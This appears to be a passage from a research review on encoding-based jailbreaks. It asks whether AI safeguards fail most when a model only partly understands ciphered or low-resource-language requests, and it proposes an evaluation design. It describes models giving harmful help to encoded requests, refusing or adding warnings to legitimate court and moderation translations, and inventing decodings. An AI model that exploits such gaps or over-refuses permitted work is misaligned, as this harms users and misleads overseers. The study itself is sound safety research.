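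Maskey and colleagues asked five models to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions in four simple encodings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average exact-match score fell from 0.71 on harmless texts to 0.46 on harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.48 to 0.42. The researchers interpret such drops as a sign that safety training suppresses decoding, but they did not count refusals.

The character-similarity scores help to check that interpretation. An exact decoding scores 1, so the average score of the failed decodings follows from the published averages. That average should be about 0.2, the usual score for unrelated text, if Claude refused, and much higher if Claude made small mistakes.

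| Encoding | Exact match, harmless texts | Exact match, harmful instructions | Similarity of failed decodings, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Morse code | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Reversed alphabet | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Bacon cipher | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

On the letter shift and Morse code, Claude almost certainly refused to decode about a third of the harmful instructions, since it could decode nearly all the harmless texts. On the reversed alphabet, most of its failures were nearly correct decodings. The same calculation gives about 0.88 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the letter shift, so their lower scores there are weak evidence that they refused.

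Some near misses may still be related to safety. Maskey and colleagues describe outputs with "boom" where the text had "bomb", which could be a decoding mistake or a softened word. The harmless and harmful texts also differed in style and subject, so one set may have been easier to decode.

However, decoding can itself cause harm if the hidden text contains dangerous instructions, because it could give a reader information they did not have. Maskey and colleagues therefore tested encoded openings of harmful answers separately, and think models should suppress these more than harmful requests. Claude's exact-match score was instead slightly higher on harmful answers (0.51) than on harmful requests (0.46).

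### Who needs the decoded text

A translator that refuses has usually just failed to do its job. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use such models for draft translations. The 100 passages, chosen for their severity, included 89 in a combined category for sexual content and content about minors. Llama 3.3 refused 6.4% of the translations and GPT-OSS 7.0%. Gemma 4 refused almost none but added a warning or comment to 26.5%, which matters in a court because a translation should contain only what the original does.

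These models read German, French and Italian well, so poor comprehension does not explain the refusals. In a smaller test on Llama 3.3, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved the refusal rate. Wuhrmann and colleagues also eliminated Llama's refusals by removing its refusal direction, but this made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests.

Moderators need harmful text decoded so they can identify it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta and two universities, compared classifying toxic posts in their original language with translating them into English first. Translating first worked better in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar posts in that language. The benefit grew with translation quality, much as Bin Safi's gains grew with decoding quality. But language models sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, which kept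 those posts from reaching the classifier. Further training on translation reduced these refusals, though it could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

Stating the purpose of a translation does not always reduce refusals. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused more often to translate social media posts when it was instructed to preserve profanity, as a faithful translation requires.

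Ordinary users have more varied needs. Someone who receives a threat in a language they cannot read needs to know what it says. Someone translating the news needs consistent treatment, which older systems did not always give. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that a sentence about an apartment exploding was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when the target language was Czech. If the user wants the model to act on an encoded message, the model should, after decoding it, treat the request as it would in plaintext. If it refuses, it should give the real reason.

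### When the decoding is wrong

A safeguard that judges decoded text depends on the decoding. In Bin Safi's procedure, a decoding mistake is fairly harmless because the model judges and answers the same text. When a model decoded a harmful Arabizi keyword as an innocent Arabic phrase, it answered the innocent phrase, which was useless to the user but not dangerous. At most 2% of replies to self-decoded Arabizi contained specific harmful content.

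The risk is greater when a separate safeguard checks one decoding while the main model works from the original message. If the safeguard decodes a phrase as "prevent cheating" and the main model correctly decodes it as "get away with cheating", the safeguard will approve a different request from the one the main model answers. The opposite mistake would block a teacher's harmless question about preventing cheating.

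Maskey and colleagues compared safeguards for GPT-4o that act before and after decoding. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, had almost no effect when it was given only the encoded input. A filter that blocks unusual-looking text stopped most of the letter-shift messages, including the harmless ones. Checks on the decoded output were far more selective. They left GPT-4o's average score on harmless texts intact and cut exact decodings of harmful instructions from 42% to about 5%. In translation or moderation, where harmful text also has to be decoded, blocking it would still be a refusal to do the task.

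But those checks worked well only where GPT-4o had decoded the text well. The table gives the average character similarity between its output and the harmful instruction. A value near 0.2 means the check blocked nearly everything.

| Encoding | No check | GPT-4o checks its own output | Llama Guard checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Letter shift | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
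| Reversed alphabet | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o could only partly read the reversed alphabet, and its check on its own output let nearly all the partial decodings through. This may often have been correct, since a decoding without the harmful words contains little to block. But a user who knows the original request could fill in the missing words, and so could a model that goes on to answer the request. The similarity scores cannot show how many of the decodings that passed were still recognisably harmful.

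## Do safeguards fail most at intermediate comprehension?

The idea that safeguards are weakest at partial comprehension could mean any of the following:

- Models refuse fewer harmful requests.
- Models give more harmful answers in total.
- Models give harmful answers to a larger share of the harmful requests they understand.

A model's refusal rate can fall even when its safeguard works as well as ever on the requests it understands. Suppose a model understands half of the harmful requests in some cipher and refuses 95% of those, the same share as in plaintext. It then refuses half as many requests as it would in plaintext, but it also gives half as many harmful answers.

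### When harmful output peaks

Let *c* be the chance that a model understands a harmful request, and *r* the chance that it refuses a request it has understood. If the model gives harmful help whenever it understands and does not refuse, and never otherwise, the chance of harmful output is:

*H* = *c*(1 − *r*)

The table shows this calculation for three invented encodings. The refusal column covers only requests the model understood, and the last column shows what would happen if *r* stayed at its plaintext level.

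| Encoding | *c* | *r* | Refused | Harmful output | Harmful output if *r* stays at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 1 | 0.95 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Partly readable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24% | 36% | 3% |
| Barely readable | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.25% |

Harmful output peaks at the partly readable encoding because, as encodings get harder to read, the model's refusals drop before its comprehension does. From the easy encoding to the partly readable one, the chance of not refusing (1 − *r*) rises 12-fold, from 0.05 to 0.6, while comprehension falls by a factor of only 1.7. From the partly readable encoding to the barely readable one, the chance of not refusing rises by half, but comprehension falls by a factor of 12.

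In general, harmful output rises with difficulty only while non-refusal grows proportionally faster than comprehension shrinks:

−*r*′ ÷ (1 − *r*) > −*c*′ ÷ *c*

Here *r*′ and *c*′ are the rates at which *r* and *c* change as difficulty increases. If *r* is constant, the left side is zero and there can be no peak. In the example, refusals would still fall from 95% to 57% to under 5%, so a falling refusal rate is not evidence of a peak.

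The formula also limits how far harm can rise. The chance of not refusing cannot exceed 1, so a model that refuses 95% of plaintext requests could become up to 20 times as harmful, but one that refuses 10% could become at most 1.1 times as harmful. Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 91% of plaintext requests in Maddula's study, so it could hardly get worse. A peak should therefore be easiest to find in models whose plaintext safeguards work well.

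The formula works only if *c* measures comprehension in ordinary use. In Bin Safi's multiple-choice test, models recovered the meaning of 73% of rewritten requests and refused 18% of those. With these values, the formula predicts harmful output 60% of the time, but specific harmful content appeared in only about 1% of replies, because the models mostly wrote about something else. The formula also assumes that a half-understood request gets a fully usable answer, which makes a peak look more likely than it is.

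### Refusals usually fall

There is strong evidence that most models refuse less in low-resource languages and romanised scripts, and often in ciphers. *SpeechJBB* tested nine models on spoken requests. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 81.5% when the speaker used one language to 69.8% when the speaker mixed two languages other than English, and it fell in eight of the nine models.

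There are exceptions, such as the Llama model that refused nearly everything written in look-alike letters. The result can also depend on how refusal is defined. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 harmful requests and 20 altered versions of each, including ciphers and translations. It counts every reply that does not substantially help with the request as a refusal, even if the reply begins with "Sure". A model that cannot read a cipher therefore gets a high refusal rate, whereas Maddula's rule would count the same replies as comprehension failures and give a lower rate.

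*SORRY-Bench* contrasts refusal with "fulfilment", meaning substantial help with the harmful request. This is close to *H*, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring total harm than how often models decline.

### Total harm in commercial models

The most detailed evidence on harm comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, in which assistants could fetch a web page that supported a harmful task. Each cell in the table below gives percentages for English, then Chinese and Hindi, then four lower-resource languages. All columns except the first cover only replies that followed a fetched page, and the last two columns come from an automated audit.

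| Models | Understood | Harmful | Refused | Failed to answer the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open, 3–14 billion parameters | 99 → 88 → 32 | 64.3 → 58.4 → 52.7 | 26 → 26 → 24 | 8 → 15 → 22 |
| Two open, 27–31 billion parameters | 100 → 97 → 79 | 56.0 → 64.2 → 62.8 | 32 → 27 → 25 | 5 → 5 → 10 |
| Four commercial | 100 → 98 → 88 | 46.5 → 67.2 → 60.7 | 48 → 28 → 32 | 3 → 3 → 5 |

The commercial models understood 98% of the requests in Chinese and Hindi, so these languages are not a case of partial comprehension, even though safeguard failures appear to peak there.

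The apparent decline in the lower-resource languages is also misleading, because the models fetched the page for many more requests in those languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fetched it for every request in Lao. The share of its answers that were harmful fell from 73.5% in English to 48.5% in Lao, but the number of harmful answers rose from about 86 to 143. Gemini would have stopped the additional requests earlier in English, and after reading the page it was apparently more likely to refuse them than the others.

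Nawal and colleagues addressed this selection problem by calculating harm in two ways. The first included only requests that had led to a fetch in English. The second took harmful answers as a share of all requests with a usable result, including those where the model never fetched the page. The table lists the commercial models' results from the best-understood language to the worst.

| Language | Understood | Harmful, requests also fetched in English | Harmful, all requests |
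|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% | 45.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinese | 98.9% | 73.5% | 30.1% |
| Hindi | 97.8% | 69.9% | 28.2% |
| Lao | 94.7% | 73.0% | 42.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 91.8% | 66.0% | 36.0% |
| Swahili | 90.8% | 77.8% | 36.6% |
| Igbo | 73.5% | 83.9% | 55.3% |

Both measures are highest in Igbo, the language the models understood least. There is no longer a peak at intermediate comprehension, and total harm mostly rises as comprehension falls. This supports the claim that partial comprehension is more dangerous than full comprehension, but it cannot show that harm falls again at still lower comprehension, because the commercial models understood nearly three quarters of the requests even in Igbo.

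### Total harm in small models

The small open models cover the harder part of the range. In the lower-resource languages, a smaller share of their replies after a fetch was harmful than in English. But they fetched the page so much more often that the share of all requests that got a harmful answer did not fall. The table compares this overall share with the one for English.

| Language | Understood | Change in total harm, in points | 95% interval |
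|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.6% | −1.3 | −5.0 to +2.4 |
| Hindi | 82.3% | +7.6 | +3.4 to +11.8 |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | +7.3 | +2.5 to +12.2 |
| Swahili | 44.0% | +8.6 | +3.9 to +13.4 |
| Lao | 27.1% | +0.6 | −4.8 to +5.9 |
| Igbo | 10.0% | +3.4 | −1.9 to +8.7 |

Total harm clearly rises in the three languages with intermediate comprehension and does not clearly change at either end of the range, as the hypothesis predicts. But this pattern is suggestive at most, because the intervals for Igbo and Swahili overlap considerably, Nawal and colleagues did not test for a peak, and the languages differ in script and training data as well as difficulty.

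The result also depends on the tool, because the fetched page was in English and already contained material that supported the harmful task. A model could therefore produce a harmful answer from the page without understanding the request. In the lower-resource languages, the small models gave harmful answers to 55.8% of the requests they had failed to summarise. This violates the assumption behind *H* = *c*(1 − *r*) that a model must understand a request to answer it harmfully. Such answers would be rare in ordinary chat, where the model has only the request.

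In ordinary chat, the small models that Maddula and Bin Safi tested mostly became less harmful as text got harder to read, although many of them refused well in plaintext and so could have become much more harmful.

A 2024 study of ciphers taught in the prompt reported that harmful output was highest for ciphers of intermediate difficulty, between those that were easy for a model and those it could not learn.

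### Mixed-language speech

*SpeechJBB* provides data for checking the condition for a rise. The rate of off-target replies to its harmless requests roughly measures how often a model fails to understand. The table shows averages across all nine models.

| Speech | Understood (*c*) | Harmful answers (*H*) | Harmful share of understood requests (*H* ÷ *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 95.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
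| English mixed with another language | 92.6% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Two languages other than English | 83.3% | 20.9% | 25.1% |

From the first row to the last, comprehension falls by a factor of 1.15, but the share of understood requests that get harmful answers rises by a factor of 1.46. Total harm rises because the second factor is larger.

The results for individual models also fit the prediction that lower starting rates have more room to rise. Five models gave harmful answers to fewer than 9% of requests written in a single language, and their rates were 1.8 to 3.1 times as high when requests mixed two languages other than English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 2.7% to 7.9%. Of the four models that started above 20%, three had rates at most 1.4 times as high with mixed languages.

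By contrast, the fourth model, SALMoNN, gave fewer harmful answers, with the rate falling from 24.8% to 10.7%. It did very badly on a separate transcription test, averaging 3.8 out of 100, so it may be below the intermediate range and understand too little to help. But it also refused 62% of harmless requests in a single language, so it may just refuse many requests whether or not they are harmful.

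The average rise of 4.5 points may overstate the effect of mixing languages. The single-language average covers five languages, including English, in which models usually gave the fewest harmful answers. The last row contains no English, so some of the rise could come from dropping English rather than from mixing languages. The rise is also small enough to be sensitive to judging errors. The automated judge agreed with human annotators on only 77% of replies in this condition, and most disagreements were about whether a reply was harmful or merely off target.

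When the researchers made the recordings harder to follow, the average across nine models rose again, from 18.4% to 24.6% at the hardest setting. The average had not begun to fall, so these experiments also show only the rising side of a possible peak.

### Harm among requests the model understood

The claim that safeguards get worse on requests a model understands is the one most directly about the safeguards themselves. Nawal and colleagues matched each harm result with the same model's attempt to summarise the same request. The table covers the lower-resource languages and leaves out requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where simply copying the page counted as harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that were harmful, first in English and then in the other language, for the same requests.

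| Models | Requests understood | Requests not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 67.9 → 71.0 | 63.8 → 53.7 |
| Larger open models | 48.2 → 52.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Commercial models | 47.8 → 67.1 | 42.7 → 70.7 |

Harm from the commercial models rose by 19 points on requests they understood, so something weakened their safeguards. The small models' safeguards hardly changed on requests the models understood, and their harm fell only on requests they didn't understand.

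Partial comprehension does not obviously explain the commercial models' results. Their harm rose even more, by 28 points, on requests they did not understand. It also rose by 12 points on understood requests in Chinese and Hindi, where they understood almost everything. A summary test may miss a slightly weaker grasp of a request, but these results fit equally well with safety training that works best in English, regardless of how much the model understands.

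Another experiment in the same study supports that alternative. Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English, translated the web page, and told the model to answer either in English or in the language of the page. The commercial models could read the request equally well in both cases. When they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi instead of English, harmful answers rose from 51.9% to 64.2% and refusals fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. In Igbo and Swahili, the rate of harmful answers barely changed on average (48.5% to 49.9%). Having to answer in another language can evidently weaken refusal without making the request harder to understand.

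Low harm is a poor sign of safety in the small models. An automated audit of their harmless replies found that when they had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 18% of those replies were refusals. In 79%, the model blamed the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For the commercial models, between 81% and 91% of harmless replies in these languages were refusals. Nobody checked the audit by hand, and some of the vague answers it counted as failures may have been deliberate caution. Even without those answers, failures and language excuses made up 62.5% of the small models' harmless replies.

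Among the six open models, a given model tended to be more harmful in languages it understood better (r = 0.42), whereas among the four commercial models, it tended to be less harmful in those languages (r = −0.39). This pattern would appear if harm peaked at intermediate comprehension, with the open models below the peak and the commercial models above it. But the commercial correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.083), and both correlations use harm after a fetch, so they have the selection problem described above. The commercial and open models also differ in their safety training, which could reverse the correlation without any peak.

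Harm rates in this study also depend on the judge. The judge counted a reply as harmful if it discussed the request without precautions, even if the reply gave no usable instructions. A second judge from another company agreed with 73% to 86% of the first judge's labels in the lower-resource languages and labelled fewer replies harmful in each of those languages.

### Models that are less safe in English

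Safeguards are sometimes weaker in English than in harder languages. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models and collected ten replies to each, about 1.9 million in all. Twenty-two configurations were less safe in English than in any other language. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

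The researchers wanted to know whether an unsafe reply came from the model, the language or the particular request. They used a *latent-variable model*, which estimates quantities that nobody can observe directly. Exam boards use the same method to separate the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions. Here the configurations are the pupils, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

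P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general |
| δ | How much safer it is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder requests are in this language overall |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

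The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) turns any score into a probability. Suppose α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −2. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so the score is 3 and the chance of a safe reply is 95%. In a language with γ = 0.5, the chance falls to 92%. If the request is also unusually hard in that language, with τ = 2, it falls to 62%. If the configuration is also much safer in that language, with δ = 2.5, the chance returns to 95%.

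The same replies could come from a difficult language with ordinary requests or an ordinary language with many difficult requests. To tell these apart, the researchers picked 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and used them as fixed points. They also assumed that τ is close to zero for most requests. On held-out results, the full model ranked safe replies above unsafe ones 94% of the time. Without τ, this fell to 89%, so the difficulty of a language depends on the request.

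According to the estimates, Grok and DeepSeek were generally safer outside English, while GPT and Claude were generally less safe. This difference between developers did not depend on using English as the reference language, and it reappeared with a second set of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English.

Counting 22 of 61 configurations overstates the number of independent cases, because the 61 are 16 models run at different randomness settings. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. With one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English, about the same proportion.

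Models may seem safer outside English partly because they fail to understand some requests. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by using another model to look for signs of incomprehension in its replies. About 2% of replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed such signs, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. But they counted every refusal as genuine, and a model can refuse a request it has misread. The check therefore probably missed some failures, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to explain the gap between English and Bengali.

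These results are evidence against a general rule that safeguards weaken as languages get harder. They are weaker evidence about partial comprehension, because the latent-variable model includes no measure of it. The researchers describe γ as the difficulty of processing a language, but they estimated it entirely from whether replies were safe. A language could have a high γ because models read it badly or because safety training covered it poorly.

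A request about how to hot-wire a car was mistranslated into Bengali as a request about how to warm one up. It had one of the highest values of τ in the study, and configurations gave a safe reply only 43% of the time. Some of the "unsafe" replies may have been harmless advice about heating a car, since the translation had lost the part that called for a refusal. A model that didn't understand the word for "hot-wire" in a correct translation would probably behave the same way, and its failure to refuse would do little harm.

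However, such errors were rare. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

### Repeating a slur while explaining it

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* found that five models understood Bangla insults less well than English ones but had the same rate of what the paper calls containment failure in both languages. The paper concludes that safety behaviour depends on the form of the words rather than their meaning. The table gives the Bangla results for four versions of the test.

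| Version | Insult understood | Insult repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Latin letters | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Broken-up spelling | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Bangla script, with step-by-step reasoning | 94.7% | 96.2% |

Containment, meaning not repeating the insults, had no simple relationship to comprehension. The models repeated more insults both when the insults were in Latin letters, which lowered comprehension, and when the models reasoned step by step, which raised it. They repeated far fewer when the spelling was broken up, but the researchers attribute this to confused and nonsensical replies and call it a "containment mirage".

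But repeating the insult is a weak measure of harm, because in these versions a student says somebody called him a name and asks what it means. A good answer may well repeat the word, and a model that avoids it could be less helpful without being safer. The results therefore cannot show whether harmful help peaks at partial comprehension.

The order of difficulty also varied between models. For example, gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of the insults in Latin letters but only 79% in Bangla script.

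### Do stronger models remove the window or move it?

Nawal and colleagues' results are consistent with the partial-comprehension window moving to harder text as models improve. In the lower-resource languages, the small models understood about a third of the requests, too little to answer properly, and harm after a fetch was lower than in English. The larger open models and the commercial ones understood most of the requests, and harm after a fetch was higher than in English.

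These groups differ in more than comprehension. Of the two larger open models, Qwen-3.5-27B became clearly more harmful outside English, while Gemma-4-31B changed little on average. Gemma already gave harmful answers 77% of the time in English, compared with 35% for Qwen, so its rate had much less room to rise.

A model that gets better at reading an encoding can produce more harmful output unless it also refuses more requests. If a later model understood every request in the partly readable encoding from the invented example but still refused only 40%, harmful output would rise from 36% to 60%. It would fall to 5% only if the model also refused 95% of them, as in plaintext. The commercial models showed a milder version of the first outcome in Chinese and Hindi, where they understood nearly everything but produced more harmful output than in English.

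If a model refused the same share of the requests it understood at every level of difficulty, *r* would be constant and there would be no peak, so the window would disappear. Some recent models come close to this in particular languages. In *TukaBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers about as rarely in African languages as in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them more than twice as often in African languages. Stronger models therefore do not all behave alike, and developers' choices about safety training seem to matter at least as much as reading ability.

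To answer this question directly, a study would have to give the same encoded requests to several generations of one model family and measure comprehension, refusal and harm for each generation. None of these studies did that. The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested also date from 2025, and current models may read Igbo too well for it to still test partial comprehension.

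## Designing an evaluation that varies decoding difficulty

To test whether safeguards are weakest when a model only partly understands a request, researchers would have to give it the same requests at many levels of decoding difficulty and measure comprehension, refusal and harm at each level. The protocol proposed below takes most of its parts from existing studies, but none of those studies combined them all.

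### Choosing the levels

Ideally, only the decoding difficulty changes from level to level. Testers could apply a single encoding to a growing share of the words in each request, much as *ICL CIPHERS* varied how much of the vocabulary it replaced. The type of encoding and the way it is announced then stay the same, so neither can explain a change in results between levels. Testers should choose the words at random and encode the same ones for every model, because a request can stay mostly readable even when the one word that makes it harmful is encoded.

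A range of ciphers or languages would be closer to what people send, but it has no natural order of difficulty. Testers could rank the encodings by how accurately the model reads them, but a curve of reading accuracy would then fall simply because the encodings were sorted that way. For such a set, it is better to plot the model's refusal rate on each encoding against its reading accuracy.

The encodings should range from ones the model reads as accurately as plaintext to ones it cannot read at all. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues included two encodings that none of their four models could decode. Reading scores for these were zero on both harmful and harmless requests, which confirmed that the test could detect complete failure. Of the seven encodings they tried, only two passed quality checks on more than one model. A small pilot would show where reading scores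 start to drop, and most of the difficulty levels (perhaps eight in total) should be placed around that point.

### Measuring reading on harmful and harmless requests

Each model should decode every request at every difficulty level, in a separate conversation from the safety test. A written decoding and a multiple-choice question are both useful, since their results often differ. Neither measures how well the model understands requests in ordinary use, so testers also need to record how often it answers the harmless requests properly. *SpeechJBB* did this with harmless recordings built in the same way as its harmful ones.

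The decoding test has to cover both harmful and harmless requests. If a model understood the harmless ones less well, it might refuse more of them for that reason alone, and the harm gap would partly measure comprehension. Zhang and colleagues originally tested decoding only on harmful requests. When they later tested both, the scores were within two percentage points of each other in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding.

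Some models will refuse to decode a harmful text. These refusals should be recorded as missing data, because counting them as failures to read would make the models look less capable than they are.

### Running the conditions

The evaluation gives the model every request, harmful or harmless, in plaintext, in the template-only condition, and at each encoded level. The harmless requests must match the harmful ones in topic. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers, but in every language it also refused many harmless requests that differed only slightly from harmful ones.

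Tests of altered text rarely include this control. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on such tests and found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected harmless requests in altered form. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, at least for small models, since a full set of conditions for one model took them between 20 and 75 minutes on a single graphics processor.

A fourth condition, encoded text with no announcement, would show whether the announcement and the altered characters have a combined effect. Suppose the harm gaps are:

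| | Ordinary characters | Altered characters |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Announcement | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The announcement alone causes a drop of 0.10 and the characters alone cause a drop of 0.20. Together they cause a drop of 0.60, so half of it occurs only when both are present. Without the fourth condition, testers would see a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 and then to 0.20, and would attribute 0.50 of it to the characters.

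### Adding honesty and instruction items

The items that test honesty can all use harmless messages. At each difficulty level, the evaluator asks the model what some messages mean and how confident it is, and tells it that it may say it cannot read them.

The honesty score should use only the messages that the model could not read. Suppose that at a hard level the model fails to read 40 of 100 messages and invents a decoding for 30 of those. At an easier level, it fails to read 10 of 100 and invents a decoding for 9. Invented decodings fall from 30% to 9% of all messages, so the model seems more honest at the easier level. But they rise from 75% to 90% of the messages it could not read. The choice of denominator could therefore determine whether a model seems least honest at partial comprehension.

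The evaluation should measure how often a model falsely claims not to understand as a share of the messages it could read. These should include harmful messages, because a model has more reason to make that claim about them.

For instruction-following, testers should put a rule that a program can check, such as a one-sentence limit, in plaintext on some items and inside the encoded message on others. If the model stops obeying the plaintext rule as the message gets harder to decode, the difficult text is interfering with instructions the model can read. The encoded rule tests whether the model can act on what it decodes. Testers could also give the model a harmless tool, instruct it in the system prompt to call the tool only if the message contains a request for it, and count the calls on messages without one. This would show whether the model acts before it has understood the message, without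 any harmful content.

### Labelling the replies

The labels should distinguish refusals, specific harmful help, harmless answers on the topic, answers to a different request, repeated text, unusable text, and replies in which the model asks for clarification or says it cannot read the message. Whoever assigns them needs to see the original request in plaintext.

Two common kinds of automated judge are unsuitable for this. The first is meant to detect harmful answers but flags answers whether or not they are harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge on replies to harmless plaintext requests. Depending on the model, the judge labelled 61% to 70% of the replies as successful attacks, all of them wrongly. On harmful requests, the success rate it gave almost exactly equalled one minus the refusal rate, so it added no information about harm.

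*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) showed, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, that researchers routinely overstated the success of attacks because yes-or-no judges gave credit for replies with nothing usable in them. It proposed a graded score for replies that are not refusals. Overstated success is a bigger concern when the model only half understands a request, because vague and off-target answers are then much more common.

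The other unsuitable judge counts repeated text as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues gave their refusal judge 1,500 "replies" that only repeated the encoded request, and it labelled every one a refusal. They had instructed it to do this, but the effect on their results was large. Two other language models relabelled a sample, and by their labels an estimated 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals were repetition or irrelevant replies.

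Zhang and colleagues recalculated each harm gap without the repeated text and rejected the result if the gap moved by more than its margin of error. This check is slightly biased because encodings with larger harm gaps failed it more often. Labelling repeated text separately from the start avoids the problem.

Harmful help is harder to judge than refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two automated judges matched a human reference on refusal for 182 and 183 of 185 replies, and on harmful help for 178 and 177. In an earlier pilot, changing the judge raised Gemini's rate of harmful help from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating part of the request changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Differences measured with one judge can therefore be fairly reliable even when the rates are not. A sweep should use the same judge throughout, and people should check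 a sample of its labels at every difficulty level because the judge may become less accurate as the replies get stranger.

Output limits can also create false differences between conditions. In the same study, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's replies, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between conditions. With a limit of 4,096, only 0.8% of Gemini's replies were cut off. Decoding uses tokens, so the limit must be high enough for the hardest level.

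### Fitting the two curves

Reading should fall along an S-shaped curve as difficulty rises, with little change at first, then a steep drop, then a floor. If *d* is the percentage of words encoded, the share of requests that the model understands is:

*c* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((*d* − *m*) ÷ *s*))

Here *m* is the midpoint, where the model understands half of the requests, and *s* sets how gradual the drop is. Guessing on a four-option test puts a floor of 25% under the score, so its curve is:

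score = 0.25 + 0.75*c*

The score at the midpoint is 62.5%. Fitting a curve without the floor would put the midpoint at too hard a level.

Refusal among understood requests gets a similar curve, which starts at the plaintext refusal rate *r*₀:

*r* = *r*₀ ÷ (1 + e^((*d* − *m*ᵣ) ÷ *s*ᵣ))

The main result is the difference between the midpoints, *m* − *m*ᵣ. A positive difference means that refusal fails at a lower decoding difficulty than reading does, as the hypothesis predicts.

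Suppose the reading curve has its midpoint at 60% of words encoded and the refusal curve at 40%, with *s* = 8 for both and *r*₀ = 0.95. The last column gives an upper limit on harmful output, using the earlier formula *c*(1 − *r*).

| Words encoded | Multiple-choice score | Understood | Refused, if understood | Harmful output, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| 20% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 12% |
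| 40% | 94% | 92% | 48% | 49% |
| 50% | 83% | 78% | 21% | 61% |
| 60% | 63% | 50% | 7% | 46% |
| 80% | 31% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| 100% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The distance is 20 points, and harmful output peaks halfway between the midpoints. Moving only the refusal midpoint changes the peak considerably:

| Refusal midpoint | Distance | Highest harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | 61% |
| 60% | 0 | 26% |
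| 80% | −20 | 6% |

A distance of zero still produces a peak, because the model refuses a smaller share of the requests it understands while it can still read many of them. With a distance of −20, harmful output stays close to its plaintext level until the model can no longer read the text.

A distance measured in "words encoded" applies to only one encoding. To compare encodings, testers can also report how much the model understands at the refusal midpoint, which is 92% in the first example.

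The refusal curve is hard to measure where the model understands little. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model would understand only about 8 at the 80% level, far too few to locate a midpoint there. Testers can then report only that the model kept refusing at least up to the difficulty at which it stopped understanding requests.

Lucky guesses make this worse. At the 80% level, 31% of the multiple-choice answers are correct but the model understands only 8% of the requests, so three quarters of the correct answers are guesses. Under Bin Safi's rule of at least three correct choices in four positions, about 12% of requests would count as understood, and nearly two fifths of those would be guesses. Requiring all four would cut that share to about one in twenty, if guesses are independent and the model always chooses correctly when it understands.

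The fitted curves may also have the wrong shape, because some models refuse more when text looks strange, so their refusal rate could rise with difficulty. Testers should plot the raw rates beside the fitted curves. They should also plot refusals of harmless requests at each difficulty level, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would seem to have a safeguard that never fails.

### Why understood requests are a biased sample

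The refusal curve uses only the requests that the model understood, and these change from level to level. Suppose that half of 200 harmful requests are blatant and half are subtle. At every level, the model refuses 90% of the blatant requests it understands and 50% of the subtle ones. In plaintext it understands all 200 and refuses 70%. In an encoding, it understands 80 blatant requests and 20 subtle ones, and refuses 72 and 10 of them, or 82%. The measured refusal rate rises by 12 points, although the model is just as likely as before to refuse each kind of request it understands.

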